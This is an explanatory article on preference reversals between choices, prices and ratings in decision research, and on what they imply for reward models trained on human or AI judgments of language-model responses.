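# Preference reversals in language models and what they mean for reward modeling

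## What a preference reversal is, and how reward models learn from judgments

A preference reversal occurs when one method of asking puts option A above option B, but a second method that should measure the same preference puts B above A. The standard example uses two bets. The first gives a 28/36 chance of winning $10, and the second gives a 3/36 chance of winning $100. When people choose one to play, most take the first. When they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most ask more for the second. The two bets have nearly the same average payoff ($7.78 and $8.33), so either ranking is reasonable on its own, but holding both at once is much harder to defend.

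Psychologists call the likely win the P-bet, for probability, and the long shot the $-bet. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reported three experiments in which people who had chosen the P-bet often bid more for the $-bet.

Such answers violate procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. Theories of rational choice need this assumption. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of this research, Slovic points out that nobody can describe a person's preferences as maximizing utility unless those preferences stay the same across equivalent procedures. A utility function assigns one number to each option, so it can't fit both the choices and the prices. Giving the P-bet the larger number fits the choices but not the prices, and giving the $-bet the larger number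 does the reverse.

Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they train a reward model, a model that learns from judgments to give each response a single score. They then use the score to train another model or to select among its outputs. Suppose the people giving the judgments favor response A under one format and response B under another. The reward model can score only one of them higher, and whoever designed the judgment form has determined which one, probably without knowing it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the practice of fitting one score back to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent anyone's preferences if they obey a few axioms. The lecture concludes that almost none of the conditions hold for feedback on language models, in part because the preferences depend on context and framing.

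Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that the usual method assumes that each person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when people disagree. They cite preference reversals as one reason to doubt that people already have preferences when they start the task. They think the assumptions plausibly hold when one response is clearly better, but they worry about ambiguous and value-laden judgments, where people may form a preference on the spot.

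### How judgments become a score

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably help people. For some tasks, developers can improve it with a program that checks answers, but no program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful. For tasks like that, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has four steps.

First, the developers take a set of prompts and sample several responses to each from a language model. (The model picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt gives different responses.) Second, a labeler (a person paid to judge responses) or an AI judge (a language model doing the same job) gives feedback on the responses. Third, the developers fit a reward model to the feedback. The reward model is commonly a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and it can score responses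 that no labeler has seen. Fourth, the developers use these scores to guide training or to select responses.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) illustrates the whole process. The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the AI judge, made about 71,000 judgments, some on single responses and some on pairs. Human labelers made about 6,000 more, which were too few to train on, so the researchers kept them for analysis. They trained separate reward models on the AI's single-response and pairwise judgments, then used each model to pick responses.

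They picked responses using best-of-n, the simplest use of a reward model. For each prompt, the system samples n responses, scores them all and outputs the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. This doesn't change the language model. To do that, developers can fine-tune it on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

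The effect of a reversal is easy to see in best-of-n sampling, which selects the response with the highest score. If collecting feedback another way had swapped the top two responses, the user would have received a different answer.

### Where preference data still matter in 2026

Automatic checks now supply much of the reward for mathematics and code. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits nearly all of that model's post-training gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its synthetic tasks and practice environments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute. It warns that a learned reward model is an approximation, with flaws that the model being trained can exploit, but acknowledges that open-ended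 helpfulness mostly cannot be checked by a program.

That leaves many tasks to judgments. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes using reward models trained on preference data to guide reinforcement learning for a conversational model in production. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage but uses an existing open reward model instead of gathering new human labels. That saves a lot of money, but a team that does this also inherits the feedback format the reward model's makers chose.

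AI judges make a good share of the judgments. Many score responses against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes for tasks where correctness isn't a yes-or-no matter. Others compare responses with each other. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) combined rubrics with pairwise preferences because they found that comparisons separated responses better than absolute scores did. In creative writing, people preferred the resulting model to the base model 70.5% of the time. In a setup reported in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the AI judge scores responses one at a time when there is a right answer and compares them in pairs when there isn't.

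Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Direct preference optimization drops the reward model but still depends on judgments, because it trains the language model directly on preference pairs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) extends nearly all of its analysis of human feedback to that method.

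### Three ways to ask

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

In a pairwise comparison, the labeler sees A and B together and picks the better one, here A. Many forms also allow a tie. On some, the labeler marks how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An answer on that scale is still a judgment about a pair, even though it is a number like a rating. Early RLHF work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties, and reduced the answers to a win or loss for training.

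A labeler who rates responses judges them one at a time. They might give A 6 out of 7 and, perhaps an hour later, give B 3 out of 7. A thumbs-up button collects a rating with only two levels. Ratings imply an order (6 beats 3, and equal ratings are a tie), so researchers can check them against comparisons of the same responses.

In a ranking, the labeler puts several responses in order. Given a third response C, which claims that the sky reflects the sea, the labeler might rank A first, B second and C third. This single answer contains three pairwise results. Lambert uses "ranking" for relative judgments in general, including a choice between two responses, and so do Bansal and colleagues, so it helps to check what the labeler saw before relying on the term.

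The formats also differ in how much labor they need. Five responses to a prompt require five ratings or one ranking, but they make ten possible pairs. Pairs are still common, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to their simplicity and natural fit with probability models of choice. Bansal and colleagues see a trade-off between ratings and comparisons. A rating records how good a response is, but that is hard to decide for something like a Shakespearean poem about roses and a lake. Comparing two such poems is easier, but the choice alone doesn't record how much better one is than the other.

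### From answers to numbers

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two responses to it, and $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the reward model's scores for them. $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge who sees both responses prefers $A$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a value between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give $A$ a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%.

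Training adjusts the reward model so that the judgments people made become as probable as possible. For one pair, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the quantity to minimize is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the chosen response already leads by two points, this loss is about 0.13. If it trails by two, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

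Both formulas use only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 3 has meaning only in comparison with another score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point, warning users not to read a score as the probability that an answer is correct. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model as "a useful approximation".

Ratings need no model of choice, because each one supplies a target number. The reward model can learn to reproduce it by minimizing the average squared error, as Bansal and colleagues did:

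$$L_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\sigma(f(x_i,y_i)) - a_i\big)^2$$

$N$ is the number of rated responses, indexed by $i$. The prompt is $x_i$, the response is $y_i$, and $f(x_i,y_i)$ is the reward model's raw score, which $\sigma$ again maps to a value between 0 and 1. The target $a_i$ is the labeler's rating, rescaled to the same range. One way to rescale a 1–7 rating is to subtract 1 and divide by 6, so a rating of 6 becomes a target of 0.83. If the reward model's score is 0.5 after applying $\sigma$, the squared error is 0.11.

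This loss depends on the level of the scores, so adding 100 to every score would ruin the fit. Both methods still give each response a single number, which puts the responses in a single order. When ratings and comparisons of the same responses disagree, a reward model trained on ratings and one trained on comparisons can each fit their own data well and still rank different responses first. Neither loss would show this disagreement, so the developer would have to collect both kinds of judgment to find it.

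### How far the parallel with bets goes

Comparing two responses is like choosing between two bets, since the judge sees both options and picks one. Scoring a response is like pricing a bet, since the judge sees only one option and gives it a number. If judges of text behave like gamblers, some responses should win head-to-head comparisons but get lower ratings than the responses they beat.

This is only an analogy, and its weak point is that a rating is not a price. In early experiments that Slovic reviews, people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like their choices between bets, depended mainly on the probabilities, while their prices depended mainly on the dollar amounts. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, had some students rate the attractiveness of bets from 0 to 80 and others state the most they would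 pay to play them. Everyone judged one bet at a time, and the two groups still ranked the bets differently.

So the gap between choosing and pricing may come less from seeing options one at a time than from answering in dollars. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, attribute it to scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to an attribute expressed in the same units as the answer. People pricing a bet give more weight to its prize because both are sums of money. A score from 1 to 7 shares no units with anything in an explanation of the sky, so the betting results don't predict which kind of response would gain from ratings. Researchers can still use the same method, which is to have people judge the same items in two ways and check whether the winners differ.

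Text also differs from bets in that a response can be wrong. Choosing either the P-bet or the $-bet is not a mistake, but giving response C a 7 is. When two formats lead to different judgments of a factual answer, labelers may simply have noticed an error when using one format and missed it when using the other.

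## Why people choose one bet and put a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic expected reversals before they ran their first test. In their earlier work, people's choices had followed the odds, while their prices had followed the sums at stake. So if one bet had good odds and the other had a big prize, people should choose the first but put a higher price on the second.

### The first experiments

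In Experiment I, 173 male undergraduates chose between the P-bet and the $-bet from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Nobody played for money. In one pair, the P-bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the $-bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are $3.95 and $3.94.

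The students chose the P-bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the $-bet in 88% of cases:

| | Higher price on the P-bet | Higher price on the $-bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $-bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the reversal in the top right cell, which was almost 14 times as common as the opposite one. The table gives shares of all cases. Among cases in which a student chose the P-bet, the reversal rate is 83%. Papers on reversals use both kinds of figure, so comparing them requires checking the denominator.

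Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), students who chose the P-bet rated their preference at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

Experiment II asked 66 students for the most they would pay to play each bet. Predicted reversals fell to 27.1% of cases and opposite ones rose to 12.7%. Sellers in Experiment I had asked $3.56 more than the average payoff for $-bets and 7 cents less for P-bets. The buyers in Experiment II didn't overprice $-bets like this. Because the experiment used 49 varied pairs, Lichtenstein and Slovic could also check which features of the bets affected choices and which affected prices. The larger the possible loss on the $-bet compared with the P-bet, the more students chose the P-bet (a correlation of 0.82), but losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated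 0.55 with the number of students who priced the $-bet higher, but −0.03 with the number who chose the P-bet.

Experiment III was much smaller, with 14 male students, but they played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Each went through the six pairs three times, heard what he had answered before, and then gave a final, binding answer. The selling prices were binding too. After a student named his price, a spin of the wheel produced a counteroffer. If it was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the counteroffer amount. Otherwise he played it. His price therefore decided whether he sold but not how much he received, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Predicted reversals still made up 32.1% of cases, against 4.8% for the opposite kind.

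Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 and tried to talk them out of their reversals. If persuasion failed, he described a money pump. Suppose a student prices the $-bet at 12 points and the P-bet at 6, but would rather play the P-bet. The experimenter sells the student the $-bet for 12, then swaps it for the P-bet, which the student prefers. He then buys the P-bet back for 6. The student has lost 6 points and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing about the money pump. Two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

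Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran the test in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 volunteers played with their own money under a professional dealer. Of the 229 times players chose the P-bet in a favorable pair, they put a higher price on the $-bet 185 times (81%). When they chose the $-bet, they put a higher price on the P-bet 10% of the time.

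The casino game also included unfavorable bets, where the $-bet carried a small chance of a large loss. Players who chose the $-bet as the less bad option later offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the P-bet 76% of the time, while the opposite pattern occurred 20% of the time. A habit of asking high prices, or a wish to keep playing, could produce the reversals on favorable bets but would work against them on unfavorable ones. The evidence on unfavorable bets is a bit weaker, though, because the researchers had to exclude 182 of the 530 pairs of prices, mostly because a player had treated one bet as good and the other as bad.

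### Economists try to remove the effect

David Grether and Charles Plott brought the finding to economists' attention in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They wrote that their experiments were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in people's winnings. They tested whether people were bargaining instead of stating what a bet was worth to them, and they had economists run the sessions. Reversals remained common even with these precautions.

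Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the payoffs and still found many reversals. Reilly (1982) put the money on the desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses, which lowered the reversal rate somewhat. Slovic credits Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) with eliminating reversals, in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. People can evidently learn to make their prices consistent with their choices, but ordinary incentives and careful instructions weren't enough.

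### Locating the inconsistency

If a person's price for a bet is worth exactly as much to them as the bet, a reversal puts their preferences in a circle. Let $P$ and $D$ stand for the P-bet and the $-bet, and $C_P$ and $C_D$ for their prices:

$$C_P \sim P \succ D \sim C_D > C_P$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the person is indifferent between two things, and $\succ$ means that they prefer the first. Read from left to right, the chain implies that the person prefers the smaller price to the larger one, although everybody would rather have more money. Either the person's preferences are intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle, or one of the prices doesn't match what the person would choose.

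Tversky and colleagues found a way to tell these apart. Alongside the two bets they offered a sure amount of money, X, and asked people to choose between X and each bet. They then looked at reversals in which X lay between the person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but prices the P-bet at $6 and the $-bet at $12, and X is $8. There are four possible results:

| P-bet or $8? | $-bet or $8? | Diagnosis |
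|---|---|---|
| $8 | $-bet | Intransitive choices |
| $8 | $8 | Price of the $-bet too high |
| P-bet | $-bet | Price of the P-bet too low |
| P-bet | $8 | Both prices off |

In the first row, the person prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $8, and $8 to the P-bet, so the choices alone are circular. In the second row, the choices are consistent, with $8 ranked first and the $-bet last. But they conflict with the price, because someone who wants $12 for the $-bet shouldn't choose $8 over it.

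People made the standard reversal, choosing the P-bet but pricing the $-bet higher, in 45% of cases, and the opposite one in 4%. Slovic reports that only 10% of the standard reversals involved intransitive choices. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the $-bet alone. In the remaining cases, about a quarter, people underpriced the P-bet, with or without overpricing the $-bet. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is higher than the person's choices imply, and the error could just as well be in the choices.

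### Two explanations from economics

The diagnosis counts against regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used in 1983 to explain reversals. In regret theory, people choosing an option anticipate how they will feel if the one they turned down would have paid more. An option's value then depends on the alternative, so a person could sensibly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such intransitive preferences would explain reversals even if pricing distorted nothing. But the theory requires people to show these cycles when they only make choices, and they did so in just a tenth of the reversals.

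Charles Holt (1986), and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra (1987), tried to keep transitivity and give up the independence axiom instead. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The counteroffer method depends on the axiom because naming a price enters you in a larger lottery, in which you may end up with the bet or one of several sums of money. For people who violate the axiom, the best price to name in that lottery may differ from what the bet is worth to them. A reversal would then show only that the method failed to measure their preferences.

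This is a good objection to experiments that used counteroffers, but reversals also occur without them. Nobody in Experiment I played any bets, so there was no lottery to distort the prices. In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) paid students without counteroffers. They drew two bets at random and let each student play the one he or she had priced higher, so only the order of the prices mattered. In 56% of pairs with matched average payoffs, the group's median answers showed a preference for the P-bet in direct comparison but a higher selling price for the $-bet.

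Tversky and colleagues also produced reversals without gambles. They offered people a guaranteed payment of either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher cash value on the later one. The independence axiom concerns risky options, so giving it up doesn't explain these reversals. The researchers also rejected an explanation based on the reduction axiom, the assumption that people treat a lottery with several stages like a single lottery with the same overall odds.

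Random slips in answering can also produce reversals. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) examine how many of the reversals such slips can explain.

### Why prices favor the large prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic's original explanation was that people who price an attractive bet start with the prize and adjust downward. They start with the prize because it is already a sum of money, while the odds are harder to convert into dollars. Some people take off a fixed amount, and others multiply by the chance of winning but ignore the possible loss. A P-bet needs little adjustment, because a 99% chance of $4 is worth nearly $4, but a $-bet needs a large reduction, and people don't reduce enough. One student in Experiment III defended his price for a $-bet by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, though his chance of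 winning was 7 in 36. When the experimenter mentioned this, he replied that he had looked at the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

Scale compatibility is a broader explanation, and it doesn't depend on a starting point. Slovic gives two reasons why an attribute might count for more when it shares units with the answer. Converting attributes from other units takes effort and introduces mistakes, which can weaken their influence, and the form of the answer draws attention to whatever matches it. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) tested this by replacing some of the money prizes with prizes like a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local movie theaters. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. That drop is substantial, but reversals were still common with nonmonetary prizes, so compatibility probably isn't the full explanation. It does fit the results for delayed payments, where people gave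 the dollar amount more weight in pricing than in choosing.

Unlike those two accounts, which concern pricing, the prominence effect concerns choice. People give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they adjust one option to match another. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to choose between two highway safety programs, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programs equally good. Someone who wrote that the program that saved more lives should cost $40 million would presumably reject it at the $55 million given in the choice problem. By that reasoning, only 4% of those people favored it. Slovic suggests that choosing the option that is best on the main attribute is easier to do and to justify than working out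 a trade-off.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic combined these ideas in a theory called contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the response mode. For a bet with probability $p$ of winning an amount $a$, one version is

$$U_i(a,p) = \log p + \alpha_i \log a$$

where $U_i$ is the value of the bet in task $i$ (choosing or pricing) and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on the amount compared with the probability. At a weight of 1, the formula ranks bets by average payoff. Below 1, it favors better odds, and above 1, bigger prizes.

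Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, fitted an equivalent formula to people's answers and got an average weight of 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices. That difference is enough to reverse the preference between the standard pair of bets. Using natural logarithms and the choice weight of 0.77, the P-bet, a 28/36 chance of $10, has a value of 1.52, higher than the 1.06 for the $-bet, a 3/36 chance of $100. With the price weight of 1.03, the $-bet has the higher value, 2.26 against 2.12.

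They also recorded eye movements to see whether people looked at different things in the two tasks. Each of the 24 participants made 100 choices and stated 100 selling prices, knowing that one answer, picked at random, would determine their pay. In 37% of the pairs with matched average payoffs, participants chose the P-bet both times they saw the pair and then priced the $-bet higher. The opposite happened in less than 1%. When people chose the P-bet both times, they priced the $-bet $10.37 higher on average, a difference that rounding is unlikely to explain.

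When choosing, people looked at a bet's probability 4.3 times on average and at its amount 3.9 times. When pricing, they looked at the amount 6.7 times and at the probability 6.1 times. These differences are small but in the direction that contingent weighting predicts. They don't measure the weights directly, since people looked at amounts more often than probabilities when pricing even though their prices gave the two nearly equal weight. The experiment also didn't establish whether looking at the prize makes people value it more or whether they look at it because it already matters more to them. Kim and colleagues suggest controlling where people look to find out.

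### Seeing options together or alone

Choosing and pricing require different forms of answer, but they also differ in that people choose between two bets and price each bet on its own. A participant in Experiment III said that his view of what the $-bet was worth had "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

Hsee (1996) kept the response scale the same and varied only whether people evaluated the options jointly or separately. Preferences still reversed. Hsee's explanation is evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a given value of an attribute is good or bad without something to compare it with. For example, when people see a used dictionary with 20,000 entries and a torn cover on its own, they can tell that the torn cover is a defect, but few know whether 20,000 entries is a lot. The number is easier to judge when they also see an undamaged dictionary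 with 10,000 entries. Attributes that are hard to evaluate alone should therefore count for more in joint evaluation.

This explanation applies to written responses more easily than scale compatibility does, because it doesn't depend on money. A labeler can usually tell whether a single answer is polite, but a missing important step may be much harder to notice without a more complete answer beside it. If so, comparisons would reward completeness more than ratings do. The experiments with bets and consumer goods don't test this prediction.

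### Ratings are not prices

Mellers, Chang and colleagues also collected attractiveness ratings. They had 48 students judge the same 36 bets in four ways and compared the results for 55 pairs with nearly equal average payoffs:

| Response mode | Pairs in which the P-bet ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Selling price | 2% |
| Buying price | 25% |
| Choice, followed by strength of preference | 60% |
| Attractiveness rating (0 to 80) | 89% |

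Prices favored the $-bet more than choices did, while ratings favored the P-bet more than choices did. Anyone who used the pricing experiments to predict how ratings differ from choices would have got the direction wrong.

Ratings and choices also ranked the bets in opposite orders, although less often than ratings and prices did. In 20% of pairs, the P-bet had the higher median rating but lost the direct comparison, and the opposite never happened. In a second experiment, 24 students knew that they would play whichever of two randomly drawn bets they had ranked higher, which gave them a financial reason to rank the bets the same way in every task. The share of pairs in which the P-bet was rated higher but not chosen still rose to 42%.

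William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn proposed expression theory in 1987 after finding reversals between ratings and prices. According to the theory, reversals arise in the last step, when people turn a judgment into an answer. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* develops the idea that people can have stable preferences and still choose A while rating B as more attractive. In this theory, a person judges how far a bet lies between its worst and best outcomes and marks the same relative position on the response scale. Suppose someone places the standard P-bet 60% of the way up and the $-bet 12%. On a price scale that runs from zero to each bet's prize, those positions become $6 and $12, so the $-bet gets the higher price. On a rating scale from 0 to 80, they become 48 and about 10, so the P-bet gets the higher rating.

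Mellers and colleagues tested this by converting ratings and prices back into relative positions. The two sets should have ranked the bets in the same order, but they didn't. The researchers proposed instead that people combine odds and prizes differently in each task:

$$R = J(c\,s + u), \qquad B = J^{*}(s\,u)$$

People add a bet's subjective probability $s$ and the subjective value of its prize $u$ when they give a rating $R$, but multiply them when they set a buying price $B$. Both $s$ and $u$ stay the same across tasks. The constant $c$ puts them on a common scale, and the functions $J$ and $J^{*}$ turn the result into an answer without changing the order.

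A 94% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $56.70 show the difference. Mellers, Chang and colleagues estimated subjective probabilities of 0.94 and 0.17, values of 3 and 24.6 for the prizes, and a constant of 101. Adding gives 98 for the likely win and 42 for the long shot, while multiplying gives 2.8 and 4.2. (Their full model for prices also adjusts for whether the person is buying or selling.) In one of the earlier experiments, students gave the likely win an average rating of 55 and an average buying price of $2.03, and gave the long shot an average rating of 42 and an average buying price of $3.12.

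Mellers and colleagues saw their results as evidence against contingent weighting as well. On the logarithmic scale that contingent weighting uses, the steps between small prizes counted for more than the steps between large prizes when people gave prices, and for less when they gave ratings. Changing one weight would multiply all the steps by the same factor, so it can't produce that pattern. Kim and colleagues think several of these mechanisms could operate together, since people might change both what they attend to and how they combine it.

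The other bets in the set also affected ratings. When most of them were poor, students rated the same 36 bets about 10 points higher on an 80-point scale than when most were good. The order of the bets stayed much the same, and prices hardly changed. But when the researchers added bets with zero or near-zero chances and prizes, most students switched from adding to multiplying, and the order of their ratings changed. Whoever puts together a batch can therefore affect the ratings without changing the question or the scale.

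*Utility invariance despite labile preferences* describes reversals outside gambling, between choices and attractiveness ratings of apartments. The attribute that people judged more important affected choices more than ratings, which fits the prominence effect. The bets fit it less well, because the odds seemed to affect ratings even more than choices. So even when people judge simple options, the direction of a reversal between ratings and choices depends on what they are judging.

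## How to test for a reversal and tell it from noise

People can give different answers to the same question. Loomes and Pogrebna asked 184 people to value two bets on four occasions, and only 16 gave each bet the same value every time. When answers vary this much, someone with a single stable preference will sometimes choose one bet and price the other higher. Disagreements between two methods therefore prove little unless they are more common, or more one-sided, than noise would make them.

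### One preference, two error rates

Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what noise alone would produce. In their null model, each person has one preference between options A and B, and it is the same in both tasks. A share $t$ of people prefer A. When choosing, people pick the option they like less with probability $r$. When pricing, they put the higher price on it with probability $s$. The errors are independent, and a reversal appears when a person makes exactly one of them:

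$$\text{Choose A, price B higher:}\quad t(1-r)s + (1-t)r(1-s)$$

$$\text{Choose B, price A higher:}\quad t\,r(1-s) + (1-t)(1-r)s$$

The first term in the top line covers people who prefer A, choose it, and then mistakenly price B higher. The second term covers people who prefer B, choose A by mistake, and correctly price B higher.

Adding the two lines gives $r(1-s)+s(1-r)$, which does not depend on $t$. If people err 10% of the time in each task, 18% of cases will be reversals, whatever people prefer. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $(2t-1)(s-r)$, which is zero when the error rates are equal, so the 18% would split into 9% each way. Unless exactly half of the people prefer each option, different error rates can make one direction more common even though nobody's preference has changed.

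In one of Grether and Plott's paid experiments, people chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher in 26% of cases, and chose the $-bet but priced the P-bet higher in 8%. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) shows that the null model reproduces these results exactly if 12% of people prefer the P-bet, 32% of choices are mistakes, and 8% of price rankings are mistakes. Most of the reversals would then come from people who prefer the $-bet and price it higher, but choose the P-bet by mistake.

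An exact fit is weak evidence for the model, because the model has three free parameters and the results contain only three independent numbers. The fit also requires people to err four times as often when choosing as when pricing. In *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, Schmidt and Hey (2004) had people make choices on three occasions and state prices on two others. They found something closer to the opposite, concluding that pricing errors accounted for a considerable fraction of reversals and choice errors for few.

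Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the null model for their own three experiments, but with a narrow test. When they solved for $t$, $t(1-t)$ had to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, and it can't exceed 0.25. They then used the nearest possible value, $t=0.5$, which implies equal numbers of reversals in both directions, and showed that the numbers weren't equal. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga objects that this only rules out $t=0.5$, and fits all three parameters instead. The model still failed in every experiment, but by much less. For Experiment I, the chi-squared statistic, a measure of misfit, fell from 338 in the original test to about 20.

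The null model can also be checked without fitting it. As long as people are right more often than wrong in both tasks, errors pull each method's results toward an even split but never past it. If most people prefer A, most should choose A and most should price A higher. In all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the majority of choices went to the P-bet and the majority of price rankings to the $-bet. In the Grether and Plott experiment, both majorities favored the $-bet, which is why the model could fit. The check assumes that everyone has the same error rates. If people who prefer A are careless at pricing and people who prefer B are careless at choosing, the majorities can differ without any reversal. The evidence is therefore better when a single judge, asked repeatedly about one pair, usually chooses one option but usually prices the other higher.

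Braga also warns against the common practice of reporting reversals as a percentage of the cases in which people chose a given bet. Suppose 20% of choices and, independently, 20% of price rankings favor the P-bet. Reversals in each direction then make up 16% of all cases. But 80% of the people who chose the P-bet reverse, compared with 20% of those who chose the $-bet, which looks like a strong asymmetry. The 83% reversal rate in Experiment I is this kind of percentage, so the shares of all cases are better evidence of an asymmetry there.

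### How much random choice explains

Loomes and Pogrebna had people make the same choices repeatedly and worked out from those choices what each bet was worth to them, so they didn't have to assume any particular error rates. If someone usually chooses a bet over £7 but usually chooses £8 over the bet, the bet is worth about £7.50 to them.

Noise can easily pass for a systematic effect. In a hypothetical example, 100 people value two bets equally on average, but their choices about the $-bet vary more. When offered a sure amount somewhat above what either bet is worth, they choose the $-bet over the money 27% of the time, but the P-bet only 7% of the time. They choose between the two bets at random. About 12 people will make circular choices in the direction of the standard reversal and about three in the other direction. That difference would be significant on a standard statistical test,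 even though the underlying preferences contain no cycle.

In their first experiment, 101 people chose between each bet and nine sure amounts, four times per amount, and chose between the two bets eight times. Ten people showed a strict reversal, meaning that the two methods ranked the bets in opposite orders, with no ties. Nine of the ten reversals were in the standard direction. The second experiment used 184 people and a new pair of bets. When the researchers inferred values from choices, the results were similar, with 13 strict reversals, 12 of them standard.

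The same 184 people also stated values directly by moving a slider. Using each person's median of four answers, Loomes and Pogrebna counted 117 standard reversals and one opposite reversal. Medians should remove most random error, so noise can't account for the jump from 12 to 117. A misplaced click also can't explain the 85 people who valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay, and still chose the P-bet all eight times.

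People who stated a high value for one $-bet also tended to state a high value for another (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the value people stated for a bet correlated only weakly with the value implied by their choices (0.17 for the $-bet). This is strong evidence that stating a value and choosing are different processes, each fairly consistent with itself.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, give random choice a larger role. Sixty people made 90 decisions each. In one version they named the sum of money that was worth as much to them as a bet. In another they started with a sum of money and named the chance of winning a prize that would be worth as much. The researchers then fitted a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which people have stable preferences but choose with some randomness:

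| Form of the answer | Standard reversals, observed | Standard, predicted | Opposite reversals, observed | Opposite, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 45% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
| Probability | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

Random choice roughly accounts for the reversals when people answer with probabilities, but not when they answer with money. In the probability version, each pair of bets could produce only one direction of reversal, so the difference between 17% and 10% has no meaning. Collins and James conclude that both random choice and the units of the answer contribute to reversals.

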